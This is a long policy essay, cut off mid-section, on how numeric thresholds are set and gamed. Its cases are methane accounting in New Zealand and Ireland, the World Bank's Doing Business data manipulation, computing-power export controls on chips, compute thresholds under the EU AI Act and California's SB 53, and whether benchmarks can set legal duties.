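Agriculture produces more than half of New Zealand's emissions, mostly as methane from livestock, according to RNZ's *New Zealand’s greenhouse gas emissions drop slightly, latest data shows* (2026). The country already had a separate target of cutting methane 24 to 47 percent below 2017 levels by 2050. In October 2025 the cabinet lowered that target to 14 to 24 percent, as IANS's *New Zealand sets 2050 farm methane cut at 14-24 per cent* reports.

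The government cited a 2024 review of methane science, ruled out a tax on farm methane and planned to review the target in 2040. According to Newton's *Carbon target tougher after 900,000-tonne miscalculation*, the government confirmed in its updated emissions plan that it will not price farm methane, but conceded that pricing would probably have reduced emissions.

Greenpeace says New Zealand's government weakened the target by almost half against the advice of the independent Climate Change Commission. The top of the target range did fall by almost half, and the bottom fell by about 42 percent. Research that Greenpeace commissioned estimates that 10 billion tonnes of emissions would go uncounted this decade if the ten largest meat and dairy exporters followed New Zealand. That estimate won't persuade supporters of GWP*, because the uncounted tonnes seem to be mainly the difference between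 two ways of counting the same methane.

### Ireland's undecided budgets

Irish law requires a "climate-neutral" economy by 2050 but does not clearly define the term. Farms produce 36 percent of Ireland's emissions, and methane makes up 70 percent of farm emissions, according to The Journal's *The government has completed just 10 of its 74 climate commitments*. About a quarter of the national total therefore depends on how Ireland counts farm methane.

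In December 2024 the Climate Change Advisory Council, which proposes Ireland's five-year limits on emissions, based its proposals on temperature neutrality instead of net-zero emissions under GWP100. It proposed 160 million tonnes for 2031–35, compared with an earlier provisional figure of 151 million, and 120 million for 2036–40, according to a presentation by Price (2025). The limits are still measured in tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, but the new goal helped determine how many tonnes Ireland could emit.

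The increase from 151 to 160 may not be entirely due to the new goal. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Friends of the Earth submission to Department of Climate, Energy and Environment* (2026) notes that better data have lowered the estimate of Irish farm emissions in 2018 by 6.8 percent since the Council calculated its first budgets. A limit in tonnes becomes easier to meet when statisticians lower their estimate of emissions, even if farmers change nothing.

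Moriarty and Daly want the government to reject temperature neutrality. The Council measured Ireland's added warming from 2021, which leaves out all earlier warming, and a paper the Council commissioned called the date "indefensibly late". The European Union defines climate neutrality as net-zero greenhouse gases, so other members would have to remove more CO₂ to make up for Irish methane. The Council has acknowledged that warming would exceed 3.6°C if everyone emitted at Ireland's rate.

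The Irish Times' *Climate action plan delayed for second year* (2026) reports that the government had not approved the budgets by January 2026. Officials said then that the budgets needed more work and that the next Climate Action Plan would have to wait for them. In March, Friends of the Earth Europe (2026) and other groups urged the climate minister to follow a parliamentary committee's recommendations and reject temperature neutrality. The Irish Times' *Ireland slips further down international ranking for climate action performance* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved a draft plan in November and expects to publish it in December. Ireland is on course to cut emissions by at most 25 percent by 2030, against a legal target of 51 percent, so a looser limit for the following decade has an obvious appeal.

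### What science can settle

Scientists can tell governments how a given path of emissions will affect the temperature, and supporters of GWP* are mostly right about that effect. A steady flow of methane adds little further warming, and GWP100 does not reflect this. But the numbers are not exact. Smith and colleagues admit that deciding when an approximation is good enough is partly subjective. Two revisions of the GWP* formula, in 2019 and 2021, together raise New Zealand's figure from 0.9 to 3.1 tonnes per person, mostly because of the first.

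Scientists can also test whether a target would achieve a stated goal if every country adopted it. Methane has caused about 0.5°C of warming so far. If every country aimed for temperature neutrality, which only stabilises methane's warming, that 0.5°C would remain. In the IPCC's scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C, global methane emissions fall by roughly half between 2020 and 2050. A government can defend temperature neutrality as a fair share for its own farmers, but it can't claim that the world would meet the Paris goal if every country did the same.

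Climate models cannot determine which year the count should start from, or whether Ireland should have to undo warming that its herds caused before 2021. The starting year plays much the same role as the fixed reference price in farm trade. The built-in-choice explanation fits this dispute well, because people objected to the reference value before most governments had used the metric.

Both sides see some merit in treating methane separately from CO₂, which would end the argument over how to convert one into the other. But New Zealand already had a separate methane target, and its government still had to decide how much of the existing warming its farmers could continue to cause.

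## What happens when an index's producer needs something from those it ranks?

World Bank staff quietly changed the data behind Doing Business, the Bank's ranking of countries by business regulation, which trade unions had already attacked for its view of labour law. The Bank lends to governments and is owned by them, and one of the changes benefited China at a time when the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. By contrast, New Zealand and Ireland argued publicly about how to count methane, so opponents could object.

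### From ten topics to one rank

By 2017 the Bank was collecting data from 190 economies on eleven topics, such as starting a business, getting electricity and registering property, and ranking countries on ten of them (Bretton Woods Project, *World Bank's Doing Business report*, 2017). Local experts answered questions about an imaginary firm that followed every rule. Bank staff then debated the answers, took comments from countries' representatives and decided what to record, which gave the staff a lot of discretion.

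Staff scored each result from 0 for the worst performance to 100 for the best. If 100 days to register a firm earned 0 and no wait earned 100, a country that took 20 days scored 80. Staff then averaged the scores within each topic, averaged the ten topic scores and ranked countries by the result. A ten-point gain on one topic therefore raised the overall score by one point, which could move a country up several places because many countries had similar scores.

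Governments cared a lot about their Doing Business rankings. In 2012 President Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. India and Morocco aimed for the top 50, and Rwanda had a government unit for reforms that the index measured. Fortune (2021) reported that investors used the index to judge how competitive a country was.

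The Bank relied on the index too. Between 2010 and 2020, it informed about 64 percent of the Bank's country strategies and an estimated 676 projects worth $15.5 billion. In some loans, a better score was a condition or a measure of success. Many governments also asked the Bank how to raise their scores, and richer ones paid for the advice.

### How China stayed 78th

Lawyers at WilmerHale, a firm the Bank hired, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), gives an almost day-by-day account of what happened to China's rank.

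From mid-2017 to April 2018, the Bank's leaders negotiated a capital increase with member governments. China was worried about how the Bank would recalculate each country's ownership share, and its officials had been complaining since May 2017 that the country's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and second-in-command to its president, Jim Yong Kim, told the investigators that the Bank would be in "very deep trouble" if the capital campaign missed its goals.

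In October the draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th. Its score had improved, but countries close to it had improved more. A manager approved the report for printing on October 16. Over the next three days, senior officials and the Doing Business team considered several ways to raise China's rank:

| Option | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data as collected | 85 | Approved for printing, then held back |
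| Add Hong Kong's data | 70 | Georgieva rejected it for political reasons |
| Use only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Higher than 85 | Dropped because it would also lift other countries |
| Change three of China's data points | 78 | Published on October 31 |

Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was then advising Georgieva, worked with the team's managers on the last option. One manager told the investigators that they looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and would do the "least damage" to the rest of the report. One change gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had one like it, so no other country's score would change. The other two changed China's scores for starting a business and paying taxes. Together the three raised its overall score by nearly a point, equivalent to a gain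 of almost ten points on a single topic.

The loan law shows why this kind of interference is hard to catch. A reviewer who looked only at that entry might have found the new score defensible. But the managers had chosen it to get the result they needed, and they had started looking for it after the report was approved.

### Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Azerbaijan

A draft of the 2020 edition listed Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia as the second. Djankov, by then a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down, and sent an employee to Jordan to check its reforms. When the reforms turned out to be real, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It added a point for the treatment of debts and lowered its figure for the time firms spent on a new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so staff changed its data as well, though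 its rank stayed the same.

Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the index scored. Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the advice would bring significant gains. Machen and colleagues conclude that the change was probably meant to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the Bank. Djankov said two senior colleagues responsible for the region had prompted the change, which they denied.

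Azerbaijan does not fit this pattern, because the Bank wanted nothing from it that would explain how it was treated. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the local experts. Staff checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he had them leave out three, which lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and took it off the list of improvers. He also brought forward a change in how the index scored protection for minority investors after learning that it would hurt Azerbaijan. The staff thought he had broken the rules, but nobody could show the investigators a written rule against what he did.

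### Who was responsible?

Georgieva had become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time the findings came out in September 2021. In an IMF statement (2021), she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings as they related to her. In a letter described in Bloomberg's *Georgieva Gives IMF Board Detailed Defense on World Bank Probe* (2021), she wrote that she had asked the team to check every data point thoroughly, and that the supposed link to the capital increase was wrong.

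Shanta Devarajan, the senior director who oversaw the index in 2017, supported Georgieva. Rappler reported him as saying that he had never felt pressure to change China's scores, and that the investigating lawyers had left out half of Georgieva's instruction, which was to credit China's reforms "without compromising the integrity of Doing Business." But the lawyers say that in his interview he acknowledged that managers had made judgement calls to accommodate geopolitics, and recalled Georgieva thanking him for doing his "bit for multilateralism."

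The IMF's board met eight times on the matter. In October 2021 it decided that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role, and expressed full confidence in her, according to *IMF backs head Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Crutsinger and Kurtenbach, 2021). The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2021) of a call with her says the investigation raised legitimate concerns but that, without further direct evidence, there was no basis for changing the IMF's leadership.

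The board judged only Georgieva's conduct, so its decision does not show that the data were sound. The Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal That Could Topple the Heads of the World* points out that two internal reviews in 2020 had already found the changes improper. One concluded that neither the method nor any new information justified them. In the other, nine of the 15 team members auditors interviewed reported direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight had complied. Georgieva may have asked only for careful checking, and her subordinates may have understood something else. A team that depends on its managers for promotions and contracts can produce a false number without an explicit order.

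### Older objections

The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business the day after the investigators submitted their findings. Many critics had wanted this for years, but for reasons that had little to do with tampering. For instance, the index counted higher corporate taxes only against a country, and would have done so even with accurate data.

The Bank had spent about a decade answering such objections. In 2008 its own evaluators criticised the index for relying on thin data and for counting the costs of labour rules to employers but not the benefits to workers. In 2010 the Bank introduced a review process for new indicators. The 2015 edition, subtitled *Going Beyond Efficiency*, began to give more weight to the quality of regulation, alongside its speed and cost. The next edition presented regulation as something society needs and business as one part of society, and the 2017 edition added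 measures of how rules treat women.

These were reasonable fixes if the problem was in the index's design choices. But changing a formula can also change ranks when no law has changed. If staff add a test of court quality and Chile does worse on it than the countries ranked near it, Chile's rank falls even though its courts are the same as last year.

In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile for large swings in its rank that he attributed to changes in method. He also said that staff's political motives had tainted the index, but a few days later he said he had seen no sign of manipulation. He resigned soon afterwards. The Center for Global Development considers his complaint about the method well founded. That complaint did not depend on proof of bad motives, because a government that had changed nothing could still suffer from a fall in its rank.

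In 2013, an independent panel had proposed a simpler remedy, which was to keep the report but drop the overall ranking. The Bank could still have published scores for the ten topics. Kim had appointed the panel partly because China objected to its own low rank. Inter Press Service reported that the panel called the choice about the ranking "the most important decision the Bank faces" regarding the report. According to Rao's *World Bank urged to stop ranking countries on ease of doing business*, Kim and the US Treasury had favoured keeping the ranking, and the Bank kept it.

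There was a fair argument for keeping the overall rank. Center for Global Development's *The Doing Business Rankings* (2013) argued that policymakers have to get ministers, legislators and journalists to agree, and that a simple message makes this easier. Dropping the rank would probably have made the 2017 episode less likely, since the officials were worried about a fall in that rank from 78 to 85. It would not have protected Jordan, which lost its place on a separate list of improvers.

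In *The demise of Doing Business*, Beck (2021) sees the episode as an example of Goodhart's law. This is partly right, because governments chased a higher rank, which made the rank worth manipulating. But World Bank employees changed the number, not the governments being ranked. Chinese officials lobbied, and the investigators did not accuse them of anything improper.

### What Business Ready changed

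The Bank launched a replacement, Business Ready, in 2024. It measures how rules work in practice as well as what is written, and it takes account of workers, consumers and the environment as well as firms. The old index could miss much of what happened in practice. In one country that had streamlined its construction permits, businesses told the Bank's evaluators that approval still required a meeting with an official who expected a bribe.

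The World Bank's latest edition, *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*, came out on December 29, 2025 and covers 101 economies. The Bank planned a fuller edition for 2026. Rewmi's *Climat Des Affaires* reports that the 2025 edition drew on about 58,000 firms and 5,000 experts, an average of more than 570 firms per economy. The experts' judgements remain easier to adjust than the firms' answers, because nobody can shift an average of several hundred answers by reconsidering one law.

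The World Bank now publishes the data, a handbook on the method, and a manual of procedures and safeguards. The manual deals with one weakness the Azerbaijan case exposed, because an employee who objects to a late change can point to a written procedure.

Business Ready also gives separate scores for regulation, public services and how efficiently the two work in practice. Doing Business led with a single rank, and readers still want one. Rewmi gives Rwanda an overall score of 67.94, the average of its three scores (72.54, 59.81 and 71.47), and puts it first in Africa. In The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026), a government official welcomes the country's place in the middle of the table.

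Opinions of the new measure differ much as they did before. Mint's *Ease of doing business* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, argues that a good result would now be worth more to India because the Bank has closed the loophole that discredited the old index. Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated as World Bank announces rebranding* (2021), written when the Bank announced its plans, complained that the Bank had not addressed its undemocratic governance or its bias towards development led by private business. Better safeguards won't satisfy this second group of critics, because they object to the Bank's purposes.

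### Does openness cure dependence?

Openness about method and data was a limited safeguard in 2017. Doing Business published both, but the altered entries were among the published figures, so anyone who recalculated China's rank from them would have got 78. To detect the interference, an outsider would have needed the experts' original answers and a record of who changed what after approval. The changes came to light because employees reported them in June 2020, more than two and a half years later and only after Djankov had left.

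The investigators suggest that nobody outside the team should see the rankings until the report is final, since Kim's staff could intervene only because they had seen the draft. They also recommend outside audits, and giving researchers the underlying data once the report is published. Combining secrecy before publication with openness afterwards seems right, because employees would be under less pressure to change a result, and anyone who did change it would be more likely to be caught.

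But the risk of discovery doesn't remove the reason to interfere. The Bank still needs its members' money and cooperation, much as an AI company that designs its own safety tests still needs to sell its models. Bank teams also still advise governments on how to improve what the Bank measures. MyJoyOnline describes a working session where Bank staff and senior officials discussed Ghana's Business Ready results. Such meetings are useful and to be expected of a development bank, but they also give its staff an interest in seeing Ghana's scores rise.

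The Bank may get little warning about conflicts of interest from the countries it ranks. Its evaluators repeatedly heard concerns about such conflicts from their colleagues, but not from the governments and other outsiders they interviewed, even when they asked directly. Several governments had sought the Bank's help because they thought it knew how to raise their scores, so they had little reason to object to the arrangement.

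The Center for Global Development's writer, who sat on a 2021 panel that proposed safeguards for the index, doubted that the safeguards could withstand manipulation ordered from the top. Romer proposed moving the Bank's research out of the Bank. That would do more to separate those who score countries from those who negotiate with them, as long as the same governments did not fund the new producer.

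## How have computing-power thresholds held up in AI and chip rules?

Computing speed seems a safer basis for a rule than the expert judgements behind Doing Business, because anyone with a chip's specifications can work out roughly how many operations it performs per second, and no official can raise the figure to please a government. The United States has used such figures for decades to decide which computers and chips need an export licence. More recently, European and Californian lawmakers have used the total computation that went into an AI model to decide which developers have extra duties.

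### Speed limits for computers

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of fast computers because other countries could use them to design weapons. It measured speed by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO, Congress's auditing agency, cautioned in 1998 that MTOPS showed a computer's raw speed, not how well it would run a particular program.

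The limits depended on the destination. These are the levels above which exporters needed a licence to sell to countries such as China and Russia:

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 Weighted TeraFLOPS, under a new formula |
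| By 2023 | 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years because ordinary computers kept getting faster. If the government had not raised it, companies would soon have needed licences for machines that anyone could buy. Officials cited continuing technological advancement when they raised the limits in 2000 (Bureau of Export Administration, *Revisions to License Exception CTP*, 2000).

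Updating a legal threshold took work, because since 1998 the president had been required to send Congress a report justifying each change. President Clinton sent three such reports between July 1999 and August 2000. When officials raised the main limit, they repeatedly forgot to update a licensing procedure that exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the rules covered single machines, even though engineers could link many cheap, unrestricted computers into a cluster. Some clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for China. An Indian computing centre that the US government had blacklisted was advertising a cluster of its own. Experts at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, pointed out that clusters were harder to run than to build, but government and industry specialists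 agreed that MTOPS had become an outdated and invalid way to decide which computers needed a licence.

The president's reports justified higher limits mainly by showing that other countries could already buy individual computers of that speed, and did not address clusters. When President Bush more than doubled the limit in 2002, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again asked for a more thorough analysis.

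Computer companies also disliked MTOPS, but they thought the controls were too strict, while its other critics thought them too weak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, the companies complained that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology and that the restrictions only hurt American business.

### The 2006 formula

The government replaced CTP in 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP overstated the scientific power of cheap processors by as much as a factor of two, because it gave credit for simple operations they had become able to do quickly for video and sound. CTP also arguably understated the power of vector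 supercomputers, which process long lists of numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives vector processors three times as much weight:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak speed in trillions of operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. At a peak speed of 1 trillion operations per second, a vector machine scores 0.9 and an ordinary machine scores 0.3, so only the vector machine needed a licence under the 0.75 limit. The Bureau called the 0.3 a rough approximation of how the two types compared across a range of programs. Canada's proposed weights for farm subsidies raised a similar difficulty, but the officials who set the computer weights had test results to base them on.

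Officials had considered counting processors or using more accurate formulas, including some that measured how fast a computer moves data between its parts. They rejected these because each was hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. They also based the limit partly on what they could enforce, since China already had powerful clusters of ordinary computers.

### Chips designed to fall below the line

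In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to control exports of the chips that companies use to train AI. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the aim as limiting China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance. A chip needed a licence if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and an interconnect speed (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) of 600 gigabytes per second. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the interconnect limit.

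Nvidia's A100 chip reached both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but an interconnect speed of 400. The A800 was legal to sell, and its slower interconnect made some difference, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data. But a year later the Bureau dropped the interconnect test, having concluded that chips below the limits could be nearly as capable for training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around interconnect speed.

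Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the replacement. It uses two figures:

Total Processing Performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

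Companies had pointed out that they could count operations in several ways under the 2022 rule, and the Bureau agreed that its instructions were inadequate. It now specified, for example, that manufacturers must ignore the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

For chips meant for data centres, the new limits were:

| TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence, usually refused |
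| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the Bureau |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the Bureau |

Performance density was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were equally powerful together. CSET explains that a lower TPP limit alone would have caught old chips and gaming chips that the government didn't want to control. But designers can also get around the density limit by making a chip larger. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 that covers 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a full licence. If the designer spreads the same circuits over 800 square millimetres, the density falls to 2.5 and the chip needs neither a licence nor notice. The larger chip costs more to make, which discourages this workaround but doesn't prevent it.

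Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It was much slower than Nvidia's best chips at arithmetic, but it could move data to and from memory faster than the H100, which Nvidia couldn't sell in China. Memory speed matters a lot when people use a finished model, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

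Nvidia did game the measure in one sense, by changing its designs to suit it. But the H20 was worse at training large models, which is what the measure was supposed to track. The officials had also chosen to track something narrow. They were mostly worried about training, while a chip's value increasingly depended on how well it ran models afterwards.

### Where the chip rules stand in late 2026

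The next change loosened the limits. In December 2025, President Trump announced that companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China if the US government received a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

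The 21,000 limit on total processing performance (TPP) is more than four times the 2022 limit. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, based on the company's published speed. The government seems to have decided which chips to allow and then set the limit just above them. That isn't dishonest, but we can learn little from the limit about how powerful a chip has to be before it becomes dangerous.

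The Bureau was much stricter about checking the figures. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must test a sample of the chips. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch. Doing Business had no comparable check on whether its published figures matched the evidence.

In November 2026 the Bureau set a limit on chips used together. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Data centres that share work count as one. The rule addresses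 much of the auditors' complaint from 2000, though a customer might still get around the limit by renting from several unconnected data centres.

A different objection to the new threshold concerns the Bureau's authority. The Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises both points. A company could accept the TPP calculation and still argue that the Bureau has no right to use it to regulate remote access.

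### Counting the operations in a training run

AI laws generally count the operations that go into a model, not the speed of the chips. For the language models these laws mainly concern, a simple estimate is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters.

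*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but less than half of California's 10²⁶.

The result can also be checked using hardware figures. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of work on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 989 trillion operations per second and typically achieved around 40 percent of that. Multiplying these gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16 percent more than the first estimate, a difference that would matter only for a model close to a threshold.

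At 40 percent of their peak speed, the 750 chips allowed under the November rule would take nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which European law presumes a model to be risky. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power under the limit to train such a model, but only slowly.

### What happens at 10²⁵ in Europe

The EU's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

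The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

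The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
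- its reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users, and its number of registered end users

Compute is therefore mainly a way to decide whom to look at first. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, which the Commission can do without a new law. This is a big improvement on the farm treaty, whose negotiators dropped a clause on reassessing the reference price. Updates are almost unavoidable because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving while the threshold stays at 10²⁵.

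### How Europe arrived at the number

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no compute threshold and no special rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament asked for duties on all "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products. But in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models and favouring codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

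The December 2023 compromise gave all providers of general-purpose models some duties, mostly to document their work, and imposed heavier duties only above the threshold. The threshold made this compromise possible because a government could accept strict rules for the largest models if it expected its own companies to remain below the threshold for a while.

Negotiators met in private, so the public documents show the parties' positions on who should be covered much more clearly than how they settled on 10²⁵. The Commission said at the time that the threshold captured the most advanced models then available, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Like the American limit of 21,000 TPP, the threshold seems to have started from particular products. Less than six weeks earlier, President Biden had picked a number ten times higher, 10²⁶, for an executive order on AI, and nobody had found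 a sudden change in danger at either figure.

### California's higher line

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other significant changes the developer makes. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year.

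The revenue test protects small companies, but it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance rather than how dangerous its models are. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal procedure or the Commission's power to designate a smaller model. From 2027, a state agency will recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but they will take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

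Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", the same phrase Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had used in 2000 about ignoring computer clusters. A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same 10²⁶ threshold. The new law required much less of developers, which probably made an imperfect threshold easier to accept.

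The US government has moved away from training-compute thresholds. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 chip rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that included export controls on the parameters of advanced models. Those controls had used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations too, but the government never enforced them.

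### Why regulators like compute

A developer has to plan a large training run in advance, so it knows before the model exists roughly how many operations the run will take. A regulator can therefore ask for safety work before release, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. The count also doesn't depend on how a tester words a question or which tools the tester provides.

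Compute is also hard to fake. A company that wanted to hide a large run would have to conceal thousands of chips, months of electricity use and very large bills. It could stay below the threshold by training less, but that would usually produce a weaker model.

However, outsiders such as journalists and rival companies often can't do the calculation, although a regulator with access to company records can easily verify the count. Meta published its parameter and token counts, but OpenAI declined to disclose the size or training compute of GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report, so independent researchers have to estimate them from indirect evidence.

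### What the count misses

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train could be matched three years later with about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the European threshold.

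In December 2024, for example, five months after releasing its 405-billion-parameter model, Meta released a 70-billion-parameter model that it described as performing similarly. The larger model was above the European threshold. With about 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smaller model, which puts it below the threshold.

Prices have fallen even faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. We can't divide the threshold by 13 each year, because the estimate mostly measures the cost of using models, which also depends on chip prices. But an ability found only in the most expensive models today will probably soon be cheap and widely available. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would then miss most of the models with that ability.

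Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a bigger gap. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens generated by a 400-billion-parameter model. By the formula, this training takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁹), or 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Under the AI Act's recitals, the count should also include compute used to generate training data, but producing the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, which adds only 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Neither figure includes the huge training run that made the stronger model's outputs valuable.

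Some improvement also comes after training. A model that gets more time to reason, or that works alongside many copies of itself, can solve problems it would otherwise fail. Neither changes the training compute that the law counts, so a developer can't avoid the problem by measuring that compute more carefully.

The threshold also covers more models as companies spend more on training. Epoch AI counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, whereas the Commission had named only two in 2023. The threshold increasingly covers models that are no longer among the most advanced, and it still misses some capable ones below it. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but make the second worse. American officials faced the same choice with MTOPS, because each increase in the limit exempted ordinary computers but also allowed more powerful clusters.

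### Can a poor proxy be the more legitimate one?

I would not expect a company to accept a heavy obligation based on a test it couldn't repeat, even if experts thought the test was a better measure of danger than compute.

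## Are capability and risk benchmarks valid enough to set legal duties?

A regulator who wants to know what a model can do, and not only how much computing power went into it, has to test it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may consider benchmark results when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, but no particular score triggers a duty. To write such a score into law, the regulator would need a test that does more than show which model is best.

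### Ranking models and certifying them

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, distinguishes two uses of the same benchmark. As a compass, it shows whether one model is better than another. As a certificate, it shows whether a model has reached some level, such as being safe enough to release. A legal threshold needs a certificate, because the duty applies to every model above it, regardless of rank.

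A benchmark can rank models reliably without reliably showing whether a model meets a fixed threshold. In 2019 researchers collected new photographs for ImageNet, a benchmark that tests whether a program can name what is in a picture. Programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, but their order hardly changed. Suppose a law covers any model that scores at least 75 percent, and two models score 86 and 80. If both scored 12 points lower on a new set of questions, the law would cover neither, even though their order stayed the same.

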